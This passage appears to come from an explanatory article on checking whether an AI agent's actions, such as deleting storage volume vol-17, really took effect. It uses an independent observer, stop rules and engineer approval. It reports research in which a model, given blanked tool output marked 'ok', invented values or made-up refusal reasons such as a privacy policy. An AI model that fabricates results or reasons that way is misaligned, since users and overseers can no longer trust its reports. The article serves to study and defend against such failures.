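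If the transcript for vol-17 contains only the word "accepted", even a perfect reader can't tell from it what happened to the volume afterwards. The benchmark in Advani's study identified failed runs by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one, and a company can often make that comparison directly.

#### Making a failed reading explicit

Models also misreport failed readings. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave a model questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool call return unusable data. The model never answered dishonestly under the main prompt when the tool returned an explicit error, but 45% of its answers were dishonest when the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value. In the dishonest answers, the model either presented a value the tool had not supplied or invented a reason for refusing,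 such as a privacy policy.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so the percentages are dated. Adding one sentence that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Sethi and colleagues inspected nine agent frameworks, and none had any instruction for this situation.

For vol-17, the observer's code should convert a timeout, an empty reply or an unreadable status to "unknown" before any model receives the result.

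### After a mismatch or an unknown result

A check is useful only if its result changes what happens next. Suppose that, once vol-17 is gone, the agent will give its 40 GB storage allowance to another team and remove the volume from the company's configuration files. These steps depend on the deletion, so they should wait for the observer:

| Result | Dependent steps | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
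| Confirmed | Go ahead | The observer saves its readings |
| Pending | Wait | The observer reads again |
| vol-17 is "available" again | Stop | The storage engineer finds out why. Another attempt needs fresh checks and a new approval. |
| The snapshot is missing | Stop | The engineer contacts the provider immediately, in case it still holds a copy |
| vol-18 is missing too | Stop | The company suspends the adapter's credential, and the engineer prepares to restore vol-18 |
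| Unknown at the deadline | Stop | The engineer investigates. Nobody sends the request again in the meantime. |

The software has to save the result of the check where later processes can read it. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed EffectMatch's saved record of a mismatch. A later step that depended on the failed action then ran in all 20 trials, while the full system blocked it every time.

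The strict rule also stops some work unnecessarily. In 90 test runs, the process ended after saving a correct result but before recording its decision. In all 90, new processes found no decision and held back the dependent steps. Someone would have had to reconcile the records before those steps could run. That delay is reasonable for deletions and payments, but a company that handles thousands of small updates would need to automate the reconciliation.

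Once a change has left EffectMatch's control, Zhang and colleagues treat any compensation as a new action that needs its own approval. If speed matters, the engineer can approve a limited recovery, such as restoring a missing volume under a new name, together with the original deletion.

The developer who asked for the deletion should receive the observer's result instead of the agent's impression of it. If all goes well, the message can state that the provider deleted vol-17, that the observer confirmed this at 13:11, and that the 02:00 snapshot is still available. If the provider still lists the volume as "deleting" at 13:32, the message should report this and name the engineer investigating.
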